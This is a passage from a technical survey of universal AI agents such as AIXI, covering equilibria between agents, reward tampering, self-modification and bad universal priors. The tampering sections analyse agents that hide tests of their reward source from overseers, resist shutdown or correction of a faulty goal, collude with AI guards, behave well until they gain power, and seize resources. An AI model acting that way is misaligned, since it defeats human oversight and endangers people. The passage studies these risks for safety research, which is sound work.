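| The game and each other's policies | Optimally | A Nash equilibrium exists, and a program with the oracle can compute it |
| The game, which repeats and has visible moves | Optimally, given their beliefs | Play approaches that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the policies | Optimally, given their beliefs | Play may never approach equilibrium |
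| Neither the game nor the policies | By Thompson sampling | The probability that each agent plays an $\varepsilon$-best response approaches 1 |

The 2016 paper treated the result for known repeated games as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues say that it did not prove this, and they supply the missing construction, a policy $\zeta$ that belongs to the class. For each other policy in the class, $\zeta$ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other policy gives it. An agent that uses $\zeta$ as its model of an opponent has a grain of truth whichever policy in the class the opponent follows.

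Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule this out. Foster and Young argued that rational agents in matching pennies choose at random only when heads and tails have exactly the same value, and that a tiny random change in the payoffs would almost surely break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle, which lets the agents predict each other, also helps make random play rational, because the way it completes programs that never halt can produce an exact tie.

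The last row of the table gives the most general result. Thompson sampling means drawing one hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. The agents don't need to know at the start that other agents exist. But they learn to respond well only to situations that actually arise, and may respond badly to others. Wyeth and colleagues also require prior probabilities that add up to 1 and that a program with the oracle can estimate. The usual universal weights add up to less than 1, so the proof does not cover them as they stand.

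### Two equilibria of the same game

We can return to the prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0.9$ to see whether an equilibrium is good for the agents. Each agent thinks the other either always defects or plays grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. Let $q$ be the probability each agent assigns to the other playing grim trigger.

If the agent cooperates in the first round, it expects 2 points per round against grim trigger. Against an agent that always defects, it loses the first round and then defects too, which is worth 0.9. If it defects from the start, it expects $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$ against grim trigger and 1 otherwise. It cooperates if

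$$2q + 0.9(1-q) > 1.2q + (1-q),$$

which holds when $q$ is above 1/9.

| Agent 1's $q$ | Agent 2's $q$ | First round | Later rounds | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Only agent 1 cooperates | Both defect | 0.9 and 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Both defect | Both defect | 1 and 1 |

Both agents have a grain of truth in every row. From the second round on, each predicts the other correctly and cannot gain by changing its policy. The equilibrium theorems therefore hold in all three cases, so they cannot guarantee that both agents earn 2. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on their initial beliefs.

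If the agents are impatient, no belief of this kind helps. At $\gamma = 0.4$, defecting against grim trigger is worth $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.2$, more than the 2 from cooperating. No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, because an agent can always secure at least 1 point per round by defecting. Permanent cooperation is therefore not a Nash equilibrium at this discount factor.

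### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that can cooperate even in such cases. These embedded agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", which assigns probabilities to whole histories, including what the agent itself does. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the agent updates its belief in a universe $\lambda$ to

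$$w(\lambda \mid ha) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)},$$

where $\rho$ is the mixture of all the universes. AIXI makes no such update, because its hypotheses take actions as inputs. Self-AIXI does predict its own actions, but it keeps those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment. (None of this yet gives an agent a model of its own hardware.)

The update matters when agents resemble each other, because an agent's own choice is then evidence about what the other will choose. Two AI systems may be copies of the same model, for example, or may have found the same solution to a similar problem.

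Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. It gives a probability of 0.4 to both agents cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting and 0.1 to each of the two mismatches. If it cooperates, it expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8, so cooperating is worth 1.6. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.2, so defecting is worth $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$, and the agent therefore cooperates. If it ignored the evidence from its own choice, it would expect the other to cooperate half the time either way, so cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2.

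Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to reason this way. Evidential decision theory recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, and recommends defecting even against an exact copy of oneself, since one's own move doesn't cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule, partly because it allows new ways to cooperate and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. The agent's cooperation depends on this rule as well as on self-prediction, since the same agent would defect in this single round if it used the causal rule.

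The amount of similarity also matters. Meulemans and colleagues measure it by the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, which is how much the agent can learn about one from knowing the other. They prove that this quantity is always positive under a universal prior over universes. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two copies in the same universe take only a little more than 1,000 bits, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000.

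But positive similarity may still be too weak to produce cooperation. In the single-round example, the information is about 0.28 bits. If the chance of a match were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the information would be only about 0.03 bits, and defecting would be worth 1.8, compared with 1.2 for cooperating.

These agents also need a grain of truth, in this case about universes that contain the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues obtain it by extending the reflective oracle to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that programs inside its own hypotheses can consult. The original convergence argument for Self-AIXI assumed a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI, and Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to find one. The argument still depends on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any class.

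Suppose two exact copies play the repeated game at $\gamma = 0.4$. Each gives probability $m$ to the other always making the same choice as itself, and $1-m$ to the other always defecting. A copy that cooperates once learns which is true, and this option is worth $2m + 0.4(1-m)$. Defecting forever is worth 1, and the copy learns nothing because the other agent defects either way. Each copy therefore cooperates if $m$ is above 3/8.

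At $m = 0.5$, the copies cooperate forever and earn 2 points per round. Two ordinary agents could not sustain this cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. At $m = 0.25$, the copies defect forever and earn 1 point per round. Each predicts the other perfectly, but neither discovers that the other would have cooperated too.

The defecting copies are in what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the agents are. An embedded equilibrium requires each policy to be the best given the agents' true similarity, so mutual defection between exact copies does not qualify. For repeated games, they prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they need further conditions to prove convergence to an embedded equilibrium. For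 more general games, where agents may see only part of what happens and may not know how rewards arise, they prove convergence to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium.

Even an embedded equilibrium in which both agents earn 2 may be bad for others. If cooperating means that each pump leaves enough water for the other, the farmer's field can still run dry, because the payoffs don't include his harvest. Evidential reasoning is also unlikely to help him much, since an AI system's choice is usually much weaker evidence about what a farmer will do than about what a copy of itself will do.

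## How the agent comes to seek control of its reward

An agent on the river whose reward comes from a gauge may find it easier to control the gauge than to pump water. This would be reward tampering, which means gaining reward by controlling the process that produces it, without doing what the designer wanted to encourage.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled tampering with an imaginary device that they called the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the world, the inner environment. In each cycle, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program $d_t$ to the box. The inner environment responds with a percept $\hat e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

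$$e_t = d_t(\hat e_t).$$

At first the program changes nothing. The inner environment can't read the program, so nobody there can react to it.

Ring and Orseau gave the box to four kinds of universal agent, which differ in what they maximise and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to 1 |
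| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined on its observations, as soon as possible | Writes the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it can rule out | Avoids constant use, because inputs it wrote itself teach it nothing about the inner environment |

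AIXI is a reward-seeking agent. Suppose it gives probability $P$ to the existence of a box and would earn $\bar r$ per cycle without using one. Relying on the box is worth at least $P$, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. Ignoring the box is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.89$, this is about 90 per cent. The bound is very cautious, because it assumes that an agent that is wrong about the box loses everything. If the agent can instead try the box for one cycle and go back to work if nothing happens, trying is worth

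$$(1-\gamma)P + \gamma\,[P + (1-P)\bar r],$$

and at $\gamma = 0.99$ this beats honest work once $P$ is above 7.5 per cent.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help if the goal refers only to observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each step of delay. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can produce the right observations in three, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1 per cent.

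The reward-seeking agent has to falsify only one number, its reward, so it can still see the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they lose sight of the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to human drug use, but point out that the agent doesn't lose its ability to reason. A person may refuse a drug because it would ruin their later years, but that reason doesn't necessarily apply to AIXI.

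Ring and Orseau present their results as statements supported by arguments, not as proven theorems. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had previously argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Neither argument explains how an agent that has only done honest work would come to suspect that it could get reward another way.

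### Two explanations for the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne offer an explanation in their 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen also explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He first assumes that the designer has a perfectly accurate magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward.

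After any amount of honest work, at least two hypotheses fit the agent's history:

- The display hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the display.
- The camera hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the display is farther from the agent's computation than the camera's image is. As long as nothing comes between the display and the camera, both models predict every reward correctly, so the agent can't learn from more training of the same kind which one the designer intended. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the same problem for an agent that should put an apricot on a plate but gets its reward from a button.

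The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the display shows 0.4. The display hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the number reaches it through the camera, and this permanently refutes the display hypothesis.

The problem arises even though the display is assumed to be right, so the designer's choice of reward is not to blame. Cohen dislikes the common term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful choice of reward would solve the problem. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process that the agent may be able to interfere with. Other hypotheses place the source of the reward even closer to the agent, in the wire behind the camera or in a cell of the computer's memory.

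One of the interviewers suggested holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent that they don't count. Cohen imagines a button that cancels the reward while someone presses it. But a slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis, "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button", also fits the new data. He thinks it might be possible to make the camera hypothesis so much more complex than the display hypothesis that the agent never takes it seriously, and he would like researchers to look into this.

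### What the argument assumes

The 2022 argument has six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview along with several ways they could fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | A fixed routine may be enough for a narrow task |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account | Designers can deliberately build an agent that doesn't; Cohen says he has designed one |
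| 3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias toward the display hypothesis | The camera hypothesis may be far more complex, as in chess |
| 4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It may have few possible actions, or care only about the next few rewards |
| 5. Its actions allow some way of taking lasting control of its reward | Its actions may have no effect outside a sealed room |
| 6. It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | It may not be much more capable than the people who oppose it |

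The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the test and then prefer to control the camera. The last two are needed to conclude that it will succeed against human resistance. Someone who rejects assumption 5 or 6 can therefore still accept that the agent would tamper if it could.

AIXI satisfies assumptions 1 and 2 by definition, at least in the sense that matters here. Its hypotheses include every computable explanation of where the reward comes from, and its planning rule takes into account what it would learn from each action. So whether AIXI runs the test depends on assumptions 3 and 4.

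Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.89 per cycle, control of the camera would yield 1, and testing loses the agent one cycle's reward if the display hypothesis is true. These numbers match those for the delusion box, so the same formula applies. If the shortest program for the camera hypothesis is $k$ bits longer than the one for the display hypothesis, and no other hypothesis matters, AIXI gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $1/(1+2^k)$.

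| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Probability above which the agent tests | Largest $k$ at which it still tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83% | It doesn't test even at $k=0$ |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 7.5% | 3 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 6 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0008% | 16 |

Each time the agent looks ten times as far ahead, it will test a hypothesis a little over three bits longer. A built-in bias toward the display hypothesis can therefore prevent the test, but a bias strong enough for one horizon may be too weak for a longer one.

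In Cohen's chess example, the bias is probably strong enough. "I get reward when I win" is a very short hypothesis. The alternative has to describe a physical computer that scores the game and that someone could interfere with, which surely takes far more than 16 extra bits. A chess program also has few ways to experiment, since it can only move pieces. But an agent that does useful work in the world already needs to understand cameras and computers. Cohen points out that once its hypotheses include such things, saying that the reward depends on the camera adds little complexity. The number of extra bits also depends on the universal machine.

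The table applies only if nobody reacts to the test. If people would shut down an agent that they caught covering the display, the agent could lose all its future reward by running the test. A capable agent would then look for an experiment that nobody notices or that looks like an accident. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find one that sacrifices little reward, which is plausible but unproven.

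AIXI pursues reward by definition. Some critics object that training a system with rewards need not produce one that pursues reward, but their objection is about trained systems, not AIXI.

### Why the agent would secure the signal

An agent that believes the camera hypothesis could tape a piece of paper in front of the lens, but people would see the paper, take it down and perhaps switch the agent off. The interviewers asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't simply change a number in its own memory, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that an agent that did only this would expect to be shut down soon afterwards. To keep receiving the highest reward, it also has to stop people from interfering.

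Even then, the agent can keep making the signal safer. If it is almost certain to receive the highest reward for the next million years, it can still reduce the remaining risk from one in a million to one in ten million, for example by building a defence against comets. People might stop there because of the effort and energy involved, but the reward doesn't penalise the agent for using energy. Cohen describes the result as a fortress around the physical process that provides the reward. People need some of the same energy to grow food, so they would compete with the agent for it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

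Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would tamper in a less catastrophic way, because people would shut it down. This seems too strong for an agent that discounts future rewards, since a late enough punishment doesn't deter it. Even if the agent gets nothing once people stop it, holding its reward at 1 is better for it than earning 0.89 per cycle honestly if it can hold out for 220 cycles at $\gamma = 0.99$, or for 2,207 at $\gamma = 0.999$. A fairly impatient agent might therefore tamper openly and get caught, which would at least give people a warning. A more patient agent would keep working honestly until it could hold out for longer, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about what it would do with more power.

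Using other AI systems as guards may not help either. If the guards also maximise reward, the agent can offer to take control and give all of them the highest reward permanently, and Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. He also expects two equally capable agents to cooperate to secure their rewards, since a defence against comets, for example, would protect both. Such cooperation requires each agent to believe the other's offer, and universal agents with pessimistic beliefs about each other can fail to cooperate even when both would gain. Designers could also make a guard's reward fall whenever the agent's rises, so that the two have nothing to agree on, but Cohen considers this standoff unstable because any small advantage for one side could end it.

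### When an agent would rewrite its own goal

An agent with access to its own code could change what it counts as success without touching the camera. A utility function $u$ gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and AIXI is the special case where that score is the latest reward. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug in it. The bug lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1, so that every history gets the highest score.

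Everitt and colleagues let every action include a choice of the agent's next utility function $u_{t+1}$ or next policy $\pi_{t+1}$. Whether the agent uses this option depends on how it evaluates the future. If $h'$ is the history after the next percept, the three possibilities they compare are

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big],\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\big],\\
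Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big].
\end{aligned}$$

In each line, $V$ continues the evaluation in the same way. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function and assumes that it will keep its current policy, even if it changes its code. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that the modified policy will choose its later actions.

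Suppose the chess agent earns 0.9 per cycle by playing well. If it sets its utility to a constant 1, it stops trying to win and would earn only 0.1 by its original utility function. The values below are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Value function | Keep the goal | Set utility to 1 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.9 | 1 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 0.9 | 0.9 | May do either |
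| Realistic | 0.9 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility is always optimal, because it guarantees the maximum score. For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have the same value, so the agent may ruin its own code by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. This last guarantee covers only the histories that actually arise, so the agent may adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it never reaches.

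Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents do well by their original goal almost by definition, since that is what their value function measures. They also prove that *every* optimal policy is safe in this way, whereas Hibbard had shown only that a safe one exists. They assume that the agent knows the effect of each modification and that a modification can't directly change its percepts.

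Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the assumption that their actions can't affect them are typically ignorant of such effects. AIXI is built this way, since it plans as if it will always choose its future actions by the same rule. So it has no incentive to rewrite its goal, but it also doesn't account for the danger of damaging the machine it runs on.

Making AIXI realistic would not stop it from tampering with the camera. A realistic agent whose goal is to receive high rewards will protect that goal, including the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the realistic chess agent might still modify the chessboard program so that it receives high reward without winning. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, likewise presents its design principle, current-RF optimization, as a solution to tampering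 with the reward function (RF). The idea is again to judge future outcomes by the current reward function.

A realistic agent also protects a goal that its designers got wrong. It will resist their attempts to correct it, and if it is supposed to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility. Giving the agent a better goal is a separate problem, for which *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world.

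### What the agent does once it controls its reward

In his talk *ASI Safety via AIXI* (2024), Hutter conjectured that an agent that has taken over its reward would still preserve itself and acquire power over resources. He invited PhD students to prove or disprove this. An agent with a permanent reward of 1 might instead be harmless, settling into a simple loop that needs hardly any power and ignoring everything else.

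A small calculation shows what the conjecture depends on. Suppose the agent receives 1 in every cycle while it controls the signal, but has a probability $q$ of losing control permanently after each cycle. Its value is then

$$V = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.910 for $q = 0.001$, 0.990 for $q = 0.0001$ and 0.999 for $q = 0.00001$. The gains from more security get smaller but never reach zero. With a delusion box, the agent receives a reward of 1 whatever ordinary actions it takes, so it can use all of them to guard the box without giving up any reward.

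So the agent gathers resources if it believes they will reduce $q$. If it believes nothing it does affects $q$, all its ordinary actions have the same value, so it has no reason to take resources or to leave them alone. If it is weak enough that taking resources would provoke an attack, it does better to hide.

A result by Ring and Orseau supports the conjecture in a special case. They let the environment overwrite the agent's code, but allow only one replacement, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to zero. They also assume that the agent knows the true environment and can still see it accurately while the box falsifies the reward. The reward is then 1 exactly as long as the original code survives. They conclude that the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Such an agent would gather resources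 whenever they improved its chances of survival, but the result doesn't establish how often resources would help.

It is less clear whether the conjecture holds for an agent that has rewritten its goal. If its utility is 1 in every possible future, a future in which it loses all its resources scores as well as any other, so it has no reason to prevent the loss. But if it gives a lower value to futures in which someone restores the old goal or switches it off, it has a reason to prevent those futures. Everitt and colleagues think such an agent might care only about survival or might not mind being shut down, but they do not work out the conditions for each outcome.

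## How the choice of universal machine can fix bad behaviour

AIXI's formula doesn't specify which universal machine to use, so two designers can follow it exactly and still build agents with different priors. A poor choice of machine causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra errors, but it can keep an agent on a nearly worthless policy forever.

### Why a predictor recovers

Any universal machine $U$ can run programs written for another machine $V$ if a fixed translating program, or compiler, comes first. If the compiler takes $c$ bits, every program gets $c$ bits longer, so for every object $x$

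$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

This is the invariance theorem. Sunehag and Hutter say that universal priors differ only by a constant factor, which here is $2^{-c}$.

The factor can be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* considers a string $s$ of a million coin tosses, which has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on an ordinary machine. It then defines a second machine that prints $s$ if its program is 0 and, if the program starts with 1, runs the rest on the ordinary machine. This machine is also universal, but it gives $s$ a probability above 1/2.

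A predictor that uses the second machine starts out expecting $s$. If the data differ from $s$, the first differing bit rules out the program that outputs $s$. The ordinary programs remain, and because each is one bit longer than on the ordinary machine, the predictor now makes the same forecasts as one that used the ordinary machine from the start. In general, a compiler of $c$ bits adds at most about $0.35c$ to Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error. Young (2026) stresses in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that such bounds are always finite but can be arbitrarily large, so a bad enough machine could mislead a predictor for longer than anyone would wait.

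Researchers in this field usually prove theorems that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) makes this a rule, counting a claim as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. Under that rule, the definition of AIXI would predict almost nothing about what the agent does.

An agent may never find out that it is wrong about an action it doesn't take, as with the two levers. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves, by constructing bad universal machines, that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

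### The indifference prior

Their first construction makes an agent indifferent between its own actions. It has nothing to do with indifference to others' goals, despite the name.

Suppose the agent has two possible actions and a lifetime of $m$ cycles, after which rewards don't count. The new machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as switches, one for each cycle. If a cycle's switch is on, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the rest of the program, which runs as it would on an ordinary machine.

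Every setting of the switches has the same weight. If an ordinary program gives a reward of 0.6 for the left lever and 0.3 for the right, half the weight now goes to versions with those rewards swapped, so each lever has an expected reward of 0.45. Experience doesn't help, because each cycle has its own switch. An agent that pulls left and receives 0.3 can infer that the first switch was on, but not whether the next one will be. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

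Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than $m$ cycles, it runs out of switches and its actions matter again. Leike and Hutter also point out that a predictor has a similar problem, since it is not guaranteed to make fewer than $m$ errors if its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits. So over a fixed lifetime, the predictor's advantage is smaller than the invariance theorem suggests.

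### The dogmatic prior

The second construction does not require a fixed lifetime. It can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy $\pi$, as long as the policy keeps earning a little reward.

Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. The punishing hypothesis $\nu$ gives the same percepts as $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, the reward is 0 from then on. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

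$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal prior, because $\xi$ gives every environment some weight. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows.

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between them. After any obedient history, their weights are

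$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad w(\xi \mid h) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are about 0.990 and 0.0099. Obeying has the same value under both hypotheses, namely what $\xi$ expects from $\pi$. Deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most

$$0.990 \times 0 + 0.0099 \times 1 = 0.0099.$$

The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Suppose $\pi$ runs the river pump for a few minutes a day and earns 0.02, while running it all day would earn 1. AIXI keeps following $\pi$, and after a million days the weights are still 0.990 and 0.0099.

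In the earlier example with two levers, a more patient agent was more willing to experiment because a bad pull wasted only one cycle. Here the agent expects to lose all future reward if it deviates once, so patience doesn't help. The agent also correctly predicts everything it experiences. It expects 0.02 from its policy and gets 0.02, as the on-policy convergence theorem guarantees. The informed agent would run the pump all day, so the fault lies in the prior rather than the objective.

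Leike later revised the proof so that the mixture doesn't need to be one of the hypotheses. The new proof gives each environment its own punishing copy and changes the weights to $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which changes little in the example.

People might be able to train the agent out of its habit by withholding reward. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* imagines an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid". If it gets 0 reward every time, its expected reward should eventually fall below $\varepsilon$, and then it would lose little by trying something else. But if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, an occasional stray reward could keep it printing the phrase.

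Another suggestion there was to make AIXI ignore probabilities below, say, one in a billion. A reply explains that this doesn't address the problem, because the bad prior gives the punishment a high probability and the truth a small one.

The damage extends to simple tasks. If the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, obeying $\pi$ earns about 1/3 per bit on average. AIXI obeys, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead escapes, because once it has learned when $\pi$ guesses wrong, it expects 0 from obeying in those cycles. It then tries the other guess, receives a reward and so refutes the punishing hypothesis.

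Leike and Hutter note that other Bayesian agents have the same weakness if one may reweight their priors freely. The one exception they give is an agent that considers only environments in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and every state remains within reach. Such an agent learns to act optimally as it looks further and further ahead, because none of its hypotheses can include a permanent punishment.

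### How far the bad machines are from ordinary ones

One might hope that a machine with such drastic effects would have to be very strange. Compiler lengths give one measure of strangeness.

| Bad machine | Bits needed to run the ordinary machine on it | Bits needed to run it on the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $m$ | Enough to describe the ordinary machine and $m$, plus a constant |
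| Dogmatic prior | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounded up, which is 7 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Enough to describe the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant |

(The weight of $\varepsilon/2$ in the 2015 proof would give 8 bits, while the weight in Leike's revised proof gives 7.)

Seven extra bits, less than one character of ordinary text, raise the bound on a predictor's total squared error by about 2.4, but they can make the difference between an agent earning 1 and earning 0.02 forever. Making the agent more stubborn doesn't take many more bits, since $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ needs only 20.

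Compiler lengths don't reveal every bad machine. Leike's thesis describes a "Gödel prior" aimed at AIXI*tl*, the cut-down version of AIXI. AIXI*tl* runs a program only after finding a proof that the program never overstates its own value. Leike's machine also searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, and it would produce an impossible value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine computes exactly what the ordinary machine computes and every program keeps its length. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* can't rule out the impossible value, and as a result it verifies no programs and never acts.

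### What happens to the claim that AIXI is optimal

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for a policy is its value in every environment, weighted by the prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi.$$

AIXI maximises $V_\xi$, so it gets the highest possible score by definition. Genewein and colleagues still use the score as a formal measure of machine intelligence, with AIXI at the top. They say that AIXI is optimal under the given prior and won't earn the most reward in every environment.

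If the agent and the score use different machines, the guarantee no longer holds. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that earns almost the least reward possible, so that it scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. Changing the score while leaving AIXI the same can also make it score badly. Suppose the score gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and every other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the score uses a universal prior chosen to favour it.

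The rigged score seems the least troubling of these, since someone who knows an agent's first move can always build a world that punishes it. The dogmatic AIXI's low score is more serious, because the agent does badly in worlds where an ordinary AIXI may do well.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the score. This objection would apply even if the universal machine were perfectly natural.

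Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property when the environments include all the computable ones.

To prove this, suppose policy B seems to beat policy A. At some point the two must choose differently after the same history. Consider an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes A's choice and 0 forever if it doesn't. B does worse than A there, so B doesn't beat A everywhere. The environment has to store only one finite history and one action, so it's computable even if A isn't. Even an agent that smashes its own pump in the first cycle is therefore Pareto optimal.

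The only standard Leike finds that is neither trivial nor relative to the prior is learning to act optimally, in the long run, in every environment. AIXI doesn't meet this standard, and agents that meet it need extra exploration, which has its own dangers. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still says objective guarantees for universal agents are difficult to prove.

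### The search for a natural machine

The obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) allows AIXI to use "any reasonable U", and Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines should count as unnatural. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggests using an ordinary programming language such as C++ with nothing odd added. Another expects trouble only from a language designed to cause it, and someone replied that they shared this intuition but that it isn't a proof.

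One could call a machine reasonable if there are short compilers in both directions between it and a reference machine. But then someone has to choose the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter observe. The test also seems too weak to rule out the dogmatic prior. If the policy $\pi$ is "do nothing", its description is very short, so the dogmatic machine may pass.

Müller tried to do without a reference machine. In his example, an unnatural machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the unnatural one. He suggested that unnatural machines are generally harder to imitate. He studied a random walk in which each step feeds the current machine a bit and moves to whichever universal machine it then behaves like, choosing the bit at random if both lead to a universal machine. If the share of time spent at each machine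 converged to a fixed value, those shares would be a natural set of weights.

Müller proved that the walk never settles. There is a chain of machines, each of which almost certainly leads to a slightly altered copy of itself, and the walk can follow this chain forever without returning. He compares it to a computer virus. He also argues that every other attempt must fail, because we can always rename the objects that the output strings stand for, and nothing in the theory favours one naming over another. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set.

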